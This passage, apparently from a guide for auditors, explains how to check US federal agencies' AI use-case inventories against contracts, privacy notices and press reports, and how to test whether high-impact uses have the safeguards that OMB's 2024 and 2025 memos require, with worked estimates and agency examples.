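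| System | Inventory | Contracts | Privacy documents | Security authorisations | Press and court records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score for claims | Listed, deployed | Order to a software company | Assessment that doesn't mention AI | Yes | Lawsuit over a stopped payment |
| Staff chatbot | Commercial file only | Order to a reseller | None found | Yes | None found |
| Transcription of phone calls | Not listed | Part of a call-centre contract | Assessment that mentions AI | Under the phone system | None found |
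| Form reader built by staff | Listed, pilot | Not applicable | None found | None found | None found |
| Face matching for identity checks | Not listed | Order to an identity company | Notice that mentions photos | None found | News report |

The analyst should ask about the call transcription and the face matching first, because the agency bought both and listed neither. Staff built the form reader, so its lack of a contract is not suspicious. The table should therefore distinguish between "none found", "not searched", "not applicable" and "exempt". "Exempt" would apply, for example, to the intelligence office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which may be using AI to analyse Americans' social media posts. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* explains that the office's tools are missing from the department's inventory because it follows separate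 national security rules that do not require public disclosure.

Three fields in the 2025 inventory help connect an entry to other records. According to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025*, an entry can give the vendor's name, the name of the system that has the security authorisation, and a link to any privacy impact assessment. Agencies must write these assessments when they plan to collect, store or share personal information. The link improves on the 2024 form, which recorded only whether the agency's senior privacy official had assessed the risks.

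It is best to follow the links first, then search for vendor and system names, and finally read the documents that might describe the same system in other words. Recording how each match was made also helps, because a shared link is much stronger evidence than a similar title. Some agencies already have part of the table. The Transportation Department has an internal system that combines its inventory with its high-impact decisions, waivers and plans for reducing risk, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. An auditor there should ask for its data before building a new table.

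Joining records can also fill in details about a system the agency has already listed. In its 2024 inventory, DHS withheld the risks of CBP One, an app for asylum applicants at the border, because they "may be law enforcement sensitive". But Just Security found extensive details about the app's AI in a privacy assessment DHS had published several months earlier.

### Matching inventories with privacy notices and public forms

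*Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes*, a July 2026 paper by Lurie, Fauser and colleagues, applied this approach to federal records. Das and colleagues describe how the researchers matched entries from the 2024 inventory to the 2025 one and compared the inventory with two other types of public record:

- **System-of-records notices.** The Privacy Act requires an agency to publish one when it keeps records about people and looks them up by name or another personal identifier.
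- **Information collection requests.** An agency sends one to OMB for approval before it puts many kinds of form or survey to the public.

These records are a useful check on the inventory because agencies must produce them whether or not anyone regards the system as AI. That also makes them hard to search for AI, since a notice about a fraud database could describe every record in it without mentioning the model that scores them. DHS's privacy assessments also do not consistently disclose AI.

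Even perfect privacy records would match only a minority of inventory entries, since agencies reported using personal information in fewer than a quarter of the 2025 entries. Information collection requests might reveal a new use earlier. Brookings reports that approval can take six to nine months, so a request could become public well before the inventory entry.

Lurie and colleagues identified three obstacles to tracking systems across these records. One is that the systems lack permanent identification numbers. Another is that the records divide systems up differently. For example, a single privacy notice might cover a case-management system with five AI uses, and the researcher has to decide whether to count that as one match or five.

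The remaining obstacle is that the inventory comes out only once a year. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agency began using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, in May 2025, according to inventory entries that FedScoop examined. DHS did not publish those entries until January 2026. An analyst comparing press reports with the inventory in autumn 2025 would have counted the app as missing, even though its first inventory deadline had not yet passed. It is safer to wait for the next inventory before calling a new tool an omission.

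### Estimating what no source shows

Suppose an agency has 60 AI uses in its inventory and 40 in its contracts, with 24 in both. The two sources together show 76 different uses (60 + 40 − 24). To estimate the total, including uses that neither source shows, an analyst can borrow a method that biologists use to count wild animals:

*N = n1 × n2 ÷ m*

The estimated total is N = n1 × n2 ÷ m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of uses in the two lists and m is the number in both. Here, the inventory lists 60 uses, the contracts show 40, and 24 appear in both, so N is 60 × 40 ÷ 24, or 100. This is because the inventory contains 24 of the 40 uses found in contracts, or 60%. If it contains the same share of all the agency's uses, its 60 entries are 60% of a total of 100. The two lists together contain 76 different uses, so about 24 are missing from both.

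Because the lists are so short, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 81 to 117 uses, so the inventory's coverage could be from about 51% to 74%. We calculate this range by assuming that every match is correct and that appearing in one list does not make a use more or less likely to appear in the other. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

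**Prominent systems make the estimate too low.** A large, well-known system is more likely than an obscure one to have both an inventory entry and a contract that mentions AI. Suppose the agency actually has 150 uses, of which 50 are well known:

| | Well-known uses | Obscure uses | All uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| In the inventory | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| In contracts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
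| In both | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Estimate from the formula | 50 | 100 | 92 |

The formula gives a total of 92 when applied to all uses at once, so the inventory appears to cover 65% of them when it really covers 40%. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct total, but the result for obscure uses depends on only two matches. If the analyst missed one of them, the estimate for that group would double to 200.

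Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that inventories and purchasing records both show "stated" adoption, which can differ from what staff do. For example, an employee's use of a personal chatbot account would normally appear in neither source, so the estimate excludes it.

**Missed matches make the estimate too high.** If the analyst in the first example recognised only 18 of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133 and coverage would appear to fall to 45%. Six false matches would instead lower the estimate to 80. Errors of this size are plausible, because Das and colleagues found up to a third more links between the 2024 and 2025 inventories than Brookings did with a simpler method.

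The overlap can also be too small because officials misunderstand what they must report. If staff do not realise that this includes contracted AI, as happened at the IRS, comparing the inventory with contracts will make the inventory's overall coverage look worse than it is.

The lists Das and Guha compared for Norway and the UK show how much the results can vary with real data. Norway's lists (179 and 65 entries, with 48 in both) give an estimate of about 242, which is probably too low because prominent systems seem more likely to appear on both lists. The British lists (133 and 135 entries, with 6 in both) give nearly 3,000, which is not a credible estimate of how many tools the UK government has. Missed matches and differences in scope could have inflated it. The formula works only if both lists cover the same organisations, period and types of system.

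A third list can help test the estimate. Suppose the invented agency's privacy documents list 30 AI uses, of which 24 are also in the inventory and 12 are also in contracts. Comparing contracts with privacy documents gives 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12), the same as before. But comparing the inventory with privacy documents gives only 75 (60 × 30 ÷ 24). These two lists probably tend to contain the same systems, perhaps because the inventory form asks for a link to the privacy assessment. The analyst should then put less weight on the 75.

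### Three kinds of gap

The joined table can reveal three kinds of gap between policy and practice. An agency may use less AI than officials have announced, use more than it has reported, or use AI without the required safeguards.

Agencies can use less AI than the government has announced. In July 2025 the White House recommended giving AI tools to every federal employee whose work could benefit. That autumn, the Energy Department wrote in its compliance plan that staff could not get the latest tools because the services were waiting for approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. FedScoop noted that the department had made the same complaint, in almost the same words, a year earlier. Energy's AI inventory meanwhile more than quadrupled, so the inventory alone would have suggested that adoption was going very well. The plan does not show how many employees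 were waiting or whether they had adequate older tools.

**More use than reported.** The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in early 2025, promoted AI to reduce spending and staff. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* refers to reports that the administration used AI to evaluate employees' replies to the "Fork in the Road" email, which offered them a chance to resign. The administration also reportedly used AI to identify contracts it considered nonessential. Brookings notes that the inventories do not account for AI deployed through DOGE.

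This is fairly strong evidence of a gap, but not of its size. Journalists could report only the tools they learned about, and some may have been one-off analyses. An agency might never list an analysis that a team starts and finishes between two inventories, so a yearly inventory is a poor way to find short projects, even ones that affect thousands of jobs.

Ascher suggests another way to find unreported AI use. When an agency proposes a regulation, it must invite public comments, and anyone can ask whether it used AI to write the proposal. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, did this when the government's personnel office proposed a rule on federal jobs, asking which product the office had used, what prompts staff had entered and how they had checked the results. Agencies probably have to give a reasoned response to comments that make legal or policy arguments for disclosure, but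 it is less clear that they must reveal every use of AI.

Under the Biden-era rules, agencies could ask OMB for a one-year extension to keep using AI that did not yet meet the required safeguards. DHS obtained five extensions, including one for Babel, which searches social media to help choose travellers for extra screening, and one for Fivecast ONYX, which analyses connections between people and scores their risk. The department's 2024 inventory gave the extensions' end date, but Just Security found no information about the tools' risks or how the department was reducing them.

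The extensions made this use legal, and the department may have done some testing that it did not publish. Even so, people could face extra screening because of Babel before the department had met all the requirements designed to protect them. Weak disclosure at DHS also continued after the Biden rules ended. In October 2026, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department and ICE had failed to meet "even the minimal transparency standards" of the Trump administration.

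### Why adoption is slow and uneven

The best evidence on the causes of the gap comes from the compliance plans that agencies published in 2025 and from Brookings, which analysed job listings and interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies. The interviews are more candid, but the plans are official statements that an auditor can check against what the agency later does.

The set of plans is incomplete. After the September deadline, FedScoop found about 20 plans and 14 AI strategies. Among the 24 large agencies, it found plans for 13, only a strategy for two, and neither document for nine. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown when FedScoop asked about their plans.

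Federal agencies have posted more than 56,000 technical job listings since 2016, but only about 1,600 (just under 3%) mentioned AI. The annual number of these listings rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8% of technical listings. But from the start of 2025 to the Brookings report in April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

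These figures are a rough guide, because not every listing leads to a hire and some listings for jobs that involve AI do not mention it. Brookings found recent listings for jobs designed to speed up AI adoption that did not mention AI or technology. Even so, the shortage is probably real. Agencies advertised at least a quarter of the AI jobs in 2024 or later, so many of the people they hired would still have been on probation, and easier to dismiss, when the 2025 cuts began.

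A lack of specialists can contribute to all three gaps. The same few people may have to build tools, decide which uses belong in the inventory and test the risky ones. If leaders judge them mainly by how many tools they launch, the reporting and testing are likely to suffer.

**Risk aversion.** Technologists who had expanded successful pilots told Brookings they needed a supervisor who explicitly gave them room to experiment. White House orders under both Biden and Trump also gave them "cover" to try new things. But the current administration has linked AI to job cuts through DOGE, which may make other employees more reluctant to adopt it. A mandate to use AI can therefore slow adoption if staff think they are helping to automate their own jobs.

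Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they have to guess what AI will cost and be able to do. The Technology Modernization Fund offers more flexible money and has supported $51 million of AI projects. But applicants need detailed multi-year plans, and they generally have to repay the fund from future savings or budgets. These terms suit projects with predictable savings better than experiments.

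**Purchasing and authorisation.** Security reviews mostly examine a product at one point in time, and a major change usually triggers another review. AI products change often, so an agency may still be reviewing one version when the vendor releases the next. FedRAMP is testing a faster process, 20x, which would also remove the need for an agency sponsor. Rules about AI itself add to the work. GAO counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach as of July 2025, though some are tasks for a single agency.

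Data and computing problems were among the most common complaints in the compliance plans. Five agencies, including Energy, DHS and the Social Security Administration, cited problems with both their data and IT infrastructure. The Transportation Department had plenty of ideas for using AI but reported "structural impediments to execution", such as limited access to computing tools and slow security processes.

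The plans can overstate how well agencies understand their problems. Energy, GSA and Veterans Affairs repeated some of the barriers they had reported in 2024 with little or no change. Nothing may have improved, or staff may have copied the old text. Two smaller agencies reported no specific barriers to using AI, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much AI they were trying to use.

### Prudence or failure?

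Supporters of faster adoption, including the federal chief information officer, see the delays as a failure of bureaucracy. Many of the barriers do look wasteful. A budget cycle that forces officials to guess prices 18 months ahead doesn't protect benefit claimants from a faulty fraud score. Making employees wait for access to software that summarises public documents can also be hard to defend, since a person can easily check the summaries.

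The case for prudence is much stronger when a tool affects people's rights or health. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* describes an algorithm for predicting chronic disease that the Veterans Health Administration was buying. The agency wrote that it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" from veterans' medical records. Delaying the purchase until the company explained how it got the data would be sensible, even if the delay kept the agency's deployment figures low.

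Brookings cites failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological harm. The Dutch failure also contributed to the fall of the government. Mistakes like these can also reduce support for useful AI. In a Pew poll, about half of Americans said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% four years earlier.

Agencies seem to be adopting some low-risk AI tools too slowly and some high-risk ones too quickly. This suggests that prudence isn't the main reason for slow adoption, since prudent agencies would be most careful with their riskiest tools. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, while staff elsewhere were waiting for ordinary office tools. Missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, but it gives little reason to think the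 delays are making AI safer.

Some critics think speed is the wrong thing to focus on. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the government has to show that high-risk AI can be governed, because its own use of AI influences industry standards and public opinion. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) is more concerned with rapid growth without enough disclosure. It praises a 2016 French law that requires the government to tell people when it automates a decision about them and to let them appeal to a human. These protections would help someone wrongly refused a benefit just as much whether the agency had adopted its software quickly or slowly.

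An auditor can judge a particular delay by asking the agency what it is waiting for. A missing test result, an unanswered question about training data or a known security flaw is a good reason to wait. If the application has been in a queue for a year and nobody has examined it, the delay is not reducing any risk.

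## Checking whether high-impact uses have their safeguards

Agencies must apply OMB's minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. To find out whether an agency has done so, an auditor can work through five questions in this order:

| Question | Where to look | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use high-impact? | The inventory; the agency's written reasons | The agency classifies its own uses |
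| Is it deployed? | The inventory; start dates; the staff who run it | The agency may call a working tool a pilot |
| Which practices apply? | OMB's memo; laws that limit appeals or disclosure | Several practices apply only "where appropriate" |
| Is there evidence for each? | Test results, signed assessments, training records | A "yes" on the form may have no document behind it |
| Is there a waiver? | The chief AI officer's written decision; the public summary | Silence can mean no waiver or an unpublished one |

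An agency that answers "no" to either of the first two questions has no safeguards to report. Changing one label can therefore exempt a use from the safeguard rules, so it makes sense to test the label first.

### What the two memos mean by "principal basis"

Commentators describe the 2025 change in wording differently. According to Brookings, the Biden administration covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and the Trump administration changed this to AI that is "the principal basis" for them. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) found that the two memos cover largely the same systems. Each account is partly right because the 2024 memo contains both phrases, which OMB used for different purposes.

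OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, already defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for certain decisions or actions. The phrase "significantly influence" appeared in an appendix listing purposes for which agencies had to presume that AI was risky. In M-25-21, OMB kept the definition but narrowed the presumption and made it easier to overturn.

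| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test in the definition | Output is "a principal basis" | Output is "a principal basis" |
| When a listed purpose triggers the presumption | AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | AI "serves as a principal basis" for the decision or action |
| Who can overturn it | Only the chief AI officer | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |
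| What they must write | A risk assessment of that system in its context | "Written documentation" |
| When OMB hears of it | Within 30 days | On request, though the memo's checklist also mentions annual reports |

Suppose an agency uses a fraud score to decide which benefit claims staff examine first. The score probably influences outcomes significantly, so the 2024 memo required the agency to presume it was rights-impacting. Only the chief AI officer could decide otherwise, after assessing the risks of that particular system. Under the 2025 memo, an official can argue that staff make the decisions, so the score is not a principal basis for them and the presumption does not apply. The score might fall outside both definitions in the end, but the 2024 memo required a risk assessment first.

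OMB also gave agencies some support for a narrow reading. Under a footnote in the 2025 memo, AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

OMB's phrase is "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so one decision can have several. OMB adds that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Homeland Security read the phrase broadly when it classified Hurricane Score, a tool that immigration officers used to rate how likely people were to abscond while their cases were pending. The department described the score as "one of many factors", as Das and colleagues found, but still labelled it high-impact.

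The safeguards changed more than the definition did. Friedler and Selbst point out that in 2025 OMB stopped requiring agencies to notify people when AI leads to a decision against them, or to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. OMB also stopped requiring agencies to look for disparities between demographic groups that may be harmful but not illegal. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo, so she has a stake in the comparison, but the texts of the two memos support her on these points. OMB kept human review and appeals, though people who do not know that an agency used AI have little reason to challenge its output.

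### Why the share of high-impact uses fell

Agencies labelled 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, or 12.3% of the inventory. A year earlier they had labelled 351 as rights- or safety-impacting, or 16.5%. The number of uses labelled as risky rose by 27%, while their share of the inventory fell.

Part of the fall comes from NASA's research projects. NASA added more than 400 entries to the inventory but reported only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. An analyst who compares only the percentages could mistake a change in what NASA reports for a more lenient approach to risk.

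The numbers for individual agencies also give reason to doubt the labels. Veterans Affairs has the most high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest inventory, including 89 uses in health and medicine, but FedScoop found that it labelled very few of its uses high-impact. The labels could still be correct, since some of its health uses may be research or office work, but the low number is a reason to read the entries.

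Agencies put another 110 uses in a separate category, "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". These uses are on OMB's list of risky purposes, but officials decided they do not meet the definition of high-impact. Homeland Security used this category most. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* counted 51 high-impact uses in the department's January 2026 inventory and 46 in this category. The Justice Department had another 32, so the two departments account for about 70% of the 110.

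One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. Homeland Security argued that the tool produces only standardised address data, and that this data is not a principal basis for any decision. Officers still decide whom to arrest, but the address can determine where they go. An auditor would need to know how officers use the addresses before judging this argument.

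### Uses that left the top category

The 110 are not mainly uses that agencies downgraded. Das and colleagues, who matched entries between years mostly by title, could trace only 16 of them to a use that was rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. More downgraded uses went straight to "not high-impact":

| Label in 2025 of linked uses that were rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
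| High-impact | 228 | 84% |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not to be | 16 | 6% |
| Not high-impact | 28 | 10% |
| Total | 272 | 100% |

In all, 44 of the 272 uses left the top category. Brookings matched fewer entries but reached almost the same result: 175 uses stayed in the category, and agencies downgraded 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including one that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Brookings also found eight uses that moved up to high-impact, including some in medical diagnosis and billing.

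If Brookings counted the 2024 entries the same way as Das and colleagues, another 79 of the 351 risky uses have no link to 2025. That is more than the 44 known downgrades, and agencies may have renamed, merged or dropped these uses. The 84% is therefore a good estimate of how often agencies kept the risk label when they kept the entry, but it does not cover every use labeled risky in 2024.

Agencies had to justify moving a use to the "presumed" category but not moving it straight to "not high-impact", even though that is the larger change. They gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they moved straight to "not high-impact", including all of those at Veterans Affairs.

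When agencies did give reasons, they were often not specific to the use. All 32 of the Justice Department's justifications are the same sentence, which restates OMB's definition in the negative. The department used that sentence for LexisNexis Accurint, a records-search product, although it described the product's output identically in both years.

Das and colleagues found 69 distinct texts among 109 justifications and suggest that agencies may have assessed broad types of AI instead of individual uses. This explanation fits the Justice Department much better than the other agencies. If no other agency used the department's sentence, the remaining 77 justifications contain 68 distinct texts, so the other agencies mostly wrote a new justification for each use.

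Even a distinct text can give a poor reason for deciding that a use is not high-impact. Several Energy Department entries state that the use is still in development and that its impact "has not been determined", which justifies postponing the decision but not ruling the use out. Customs and Border Protection argued that face matching at airline check-in was optional for travellers, which matters for consent but does not show whether the match is a principal basis for letting someone check in. Another Homeland Security entry limits results to "investigative leads" without explaining how analysts weigh a match.

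The most useful test is to compare similar uses. The Justice Department has two entries for PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs labelled the tool high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not. Veterans Affairs reported the same output for two products, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95, but only the first kept its high-impact label. There may be good reasons for both differences, but none appear in the entries.

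### Which uses count as deployed

Only about half of the high-impact uses, those already deployed, have to answer the questions on safeguards. Das and colleagues report that 102 of these, or 44.9%, had no answer on potential impacts, which implies that about 227 are deployed. The other 218 or so high-impact uses are plans, pilots, retired uses or entries without a clear stage.

The stage label can be as doubtful as the risk label, as changes at Homeland Security show. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department updated its inventory in July 2026 and revised several stages:

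- **Language translation in immigration interviews.** The January inventory listed the tool as pre-deployment. The July version marked it as deployed, with a start date of June 2025.
- **Detection of people in distress at sea.** The January inventory called this Coast Guard tool a pilot, but it had been operational since September 2024.
- **Licence plate capture and analysis.** Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved this tool from deployed back to pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the answers on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".

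Small, short pilots that the chief AI officer has certified are exempt, but the agency must keep a central record of the certification. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. An auditor of the licence plate tool could ask for the certification, the end date and the number of officers using it. If ICE cannot produce the certification and end date, or if officers use the tool as widely as before, the new label has changed only how the tool is recorded.

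### What evidence to ask for

The inventory form is only a starting point. The next table sets out what could support each answer, and where OMB's wording allows exceptions.

| Practice | Evidence to ask for | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Results that reflect real conditions, dated before launch, and a plan for reducing risks | None. If the vendor withholds the code, the agency must test the product from outside |
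| Impact assessment | A document with the independent reviewer's comments and the signature of whoever accepted the risk | None |
| Monitoring | Later test results, notes from human reviews and a list of fixes | "Where feasible" |
| Operator training | Material about that system, attendance records and assessments | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Written rules on who can reject an output, and records of them doing so | A fail-safe is needed only "when practicable" |
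| Appeals | Instructions for the public, and the number and results of appeals | "When appropriate"; an existing process will do |
| Feedback | A working channel for comments, and changes that resulted | "Where appropriate" |

A completed field shows that someone at the agency made a statement about a safeguard. This is somewhat useful because an auditor can ask for the supporting document and an inspector general can hold the agency to its answer. But the field does not show that the test was rigorous enough, that operators understood the training, or that anyone has ever won an appeal.

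Some completed fields contain hardly any information. ICE was already using a résumé-screening tool when its entry stated that officials would identify the tool's potential impacts during the impact assessment. In many Justice Department entries, the answer to every question on safeguards is that the person responsible relied on the department's "AI governance practices". Another entry at least describes a process, in which errors go to a "manual resolution queue" where trained staff deal with them. An auditor could ask how many cases the queue receives and how long they wait.

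Operator training had one of the weakest results. Agencies reported established training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses, or about 41, mostly at Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. The Justice Department listed training as in progress for every entry, and Veterans Affairs left the question blank for every use. Even agencies that reported established training did not explain in their entries what operators learn about interpreting or overruling the AI.

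The Department of Veterans Affairs strongly affects all these figures. It accounted for 94 of the 102 blank answers on potential impacts. If those 94 answers covered all of its deployed high-impact uses, as its later update suggests, the rest of the government left 8 of 133 blank, or 6%. Without the department, the share of uses with established training would be 31%.

If Brookings counted the same 227 uses, its finding that over 85% lacked some required information means at least 193 were incomplete. Even if all 94 Veterans Affairs uses were among them, at least 99 of the other 133, or 74%, were incomplete too. So although the blanks on potential impacts came largely from Veterans Affairs, incomplete reporting on safeguards as a whole was also common elsewhere.

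### The deadline of 3 April 2026

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the practices for high-impact uses or stop using them. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies around that date and checked their inventories. These were some of the results:

| Agency | What it did or reported |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others to pre-deployment or retired |
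| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, which removes personal details from text; reported that it had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as in progress and independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records-management system as not high-impact; had not finished the safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
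| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Reported that it had not needed to stop any use; published an inventory without risk labels |

The Veterans Affairs update filled in 90 entries and removed four. If nothing else had changed, this would have cut the government-wide share of deployed high-impact uses with missing information from over 85% to roughly 45%. One agency's update can therefore change the figure substantially without any new evidence from outside the agency.

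It is harder to tell what changed for veterans. The department may already have had the safeguards and only published them in April, which Friedler had suggested was possible when its fields were blank. Or it may have completed them during the 12 months OMB allowed. The dates and signatures on 90 impact assessments could show which happened. For the four uses the department moved out of scope, a reviewer would have to check whether doctors or other staff have really stopped using them.

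The Energy Department's relabelling may be correct, although it looks bad. The two uses were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An office assistant that only drafts emails should never have had the label, but the label might be right for one that helps decide who gets a security pass. Readers can't tell from the product's name what staff use Copilot for.

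The GSA's statement means little without risk labels, because nobody outside the agency can tell which of its uses had to comply. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. There is already reason to doubt this for the Small Business Administration, which later disagreed with its inspector general about whether a fraud-detection pilot was high-impact.

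The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update in time for its article. They may still have met the deadline, because OMB required agencies to document the safeguards by 3 April and be ready to report them, but not to publish a new inventory that day. Agencies did have to publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact was not.

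Homeland Security was partly shut down when the deadline passed. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, since the department had known the date in advance. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, added that agencies had been preparing similar safeguards since March 2024. His point is strong, because the Biden memo had set the first deadline for December 2024.

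No agency in FedScoop's account named a use it had stopped because a safeguard was missing. Labor and NASA discussed uses only in general terms. The rule to comply or stop may have had an effect, but the public record for April mostly shows agencies completing forms, changing labels and moving uses to other stages.

### Homeland Security in July

In January, Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify, its facial recognition app, as deployed and high-impact. ICE had not yet finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring plan, and had set up neither a fail-safe nor a way to appeal. This was not yet a breach, because the deadline had not passed. From 3 April, ICE had to have the safeguards in place, hold a waiver or stop using the app. The public could not see which it had done until the department's update in July, more than three months after the deadline.

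The update filled in most of the missing fields on high-impact uses but removed some information. Customs and Border Protection decided that an app for verifying travellers' identity was not high-impact after all, gave no justification, and deleted the safeguard answers it had already published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set". OMB requires a public summary of each such decision, so the agency broke that rule unless it published its reasons elsewhere or had legal grounds to withhold them.

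The department handled another downgrade better, explaining that the Consular Consolidated Database works as an advanced search of visa applicants' records and that its output is not a principal basis for decisions. But officers use the tool's facial recognition to detect visa fraud, so checking what happens to applicants after a match would test the department's explanation.

The Transportation Security Administration relabelled its "Answer Engine" screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked appeals as "not applicable". Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling. The agency may have meant that travellers can appeal in some other way, but if so, it should have named the process.

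ICE retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since February 2019, and the résumé-screening tool, which it had introduced only in January 2026. The department did not explain either decision, so the retirements are not clear evidence that the safeguard rules worked. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score had not been useful. Before ICE retired the score, the department had changed its answer on appeals. In 2024 it reported an established process for contesting the outcome, and in 2025 it reported that the law ruled out an appeal. It did not explain the change or say what had happened to people who relied on the earlier process.

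### Why waivers are rare

The one waiver FedScoop identified in April covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department reported that its chief AI officer had waived the independent review. But the department also labelled the tool as not high-impact, and such tools need no waiver. So this example does not show an agency using a waiver to keep a high-impact tool in operation.

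Few waivers could mean that agencies have met the requirements. It could also mean that they have easier ways to avoid them:

| Route | Who decides | What they must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The chief AI officer in person | A risk assessment of that system, a report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and a new certification every year |
| "Presumed, but determined not high-impact" | An appropriate official | Written documentation and a public summary |
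| "Not high-impact", outside the presumed categories | The agency | No written justification in the inventory |
| Return to pilot | The chief AI officer | A certification that the agency records centrally |

An agency that wants to avoid a difficult safeguard has little reason to grant a waiver when it has easier alternatives, such as deciding that the use isn't high-impact. Agencies have made that decision for 110 uses, while only one waiver is known. Easier alternatives seem at least as likely as full compliance to explain why waivers are so rare. Waivers would be better for oversight, because an agency that grants one admits that the use is high-impact and names the practice it is skipping.

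If an agency has no waivers and has not ruled out any presumed high-impact uses, OMB requires it to say so publicly. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers in their use cases. An auditor should look for the statement elsewhere on the agency's website and, if it is missing, ask for the central list that the chief AI officer must keep.

### When a human makes the final decision

Agencies mostly defend low-risk labels by arguing that the AI only informs a person, who then decides. This is sometimes right. If a tool finds the relevant page in a 300-page file, the official can still read the page and reach their own conclusion. Requiring full testing and appeals for every search tool would also take specialists away from riskier systems.

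The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, made the most detailed version of this case on 27 August 2026. In OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, it reported that hiring takes an average of 87 days and that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) lists four kinds of use that it considers generally not high-impact:

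- drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions
- helping staff evaluate applicants, for example by screening or summarising résumés
- checking that a file is complete before a job offer
- analysing hiring results in aggregate

The second is the most controversial. OMB presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact, but OPM argues that the AI is usually not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the application and justifies the decision using the original documents. OPM extends this reasoning to AI that rates or ranks candidates if, among other conditions, an authorised official reviews and certifies the results. OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but they are not official OMB decisions, and each agency must still make and document its own.

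OPM tells agencies to identify what "in fact" justifies the decision. If officials merely sign off on the AI's output, or reject an applicant by repeating the AI's reasons without checking them, the use is high-impact and needs the full safeguards. By this standard, the Justice Department's single sentence would be inadequate for all 32 of its uses, because it gives no evidence of how anyone reviews the output.

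Critics doubt that the distinction will work in practice. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but warned that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without being subject to the safeguards. Wirtschafter called the principal-basis test "extremely narrow". Friedler would prefer to ask, "Is it part of the decision-making process?" That question would be easier to answer and harder to evade, but it would also cover many search and translation tools. It would depart from both memos, since even the one she contributed to relied on "principal basis".

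The critics' argument is strongest for tools that sort people before anyone reviews their cases. The Social Security Administration uses one model to find disability claims that staff can probably approve quickly, and others to flag decisions likely to contain errors. A person makes each final decision, but the models affect who gets a quick answer and who gets extra scrutiny. Das and colleagues found that agencies had labelled almost half of such sorting tools high-impact. For the rest, human review of the final decision would not reveal that the model had wrongly left a claim at the back of the queue.

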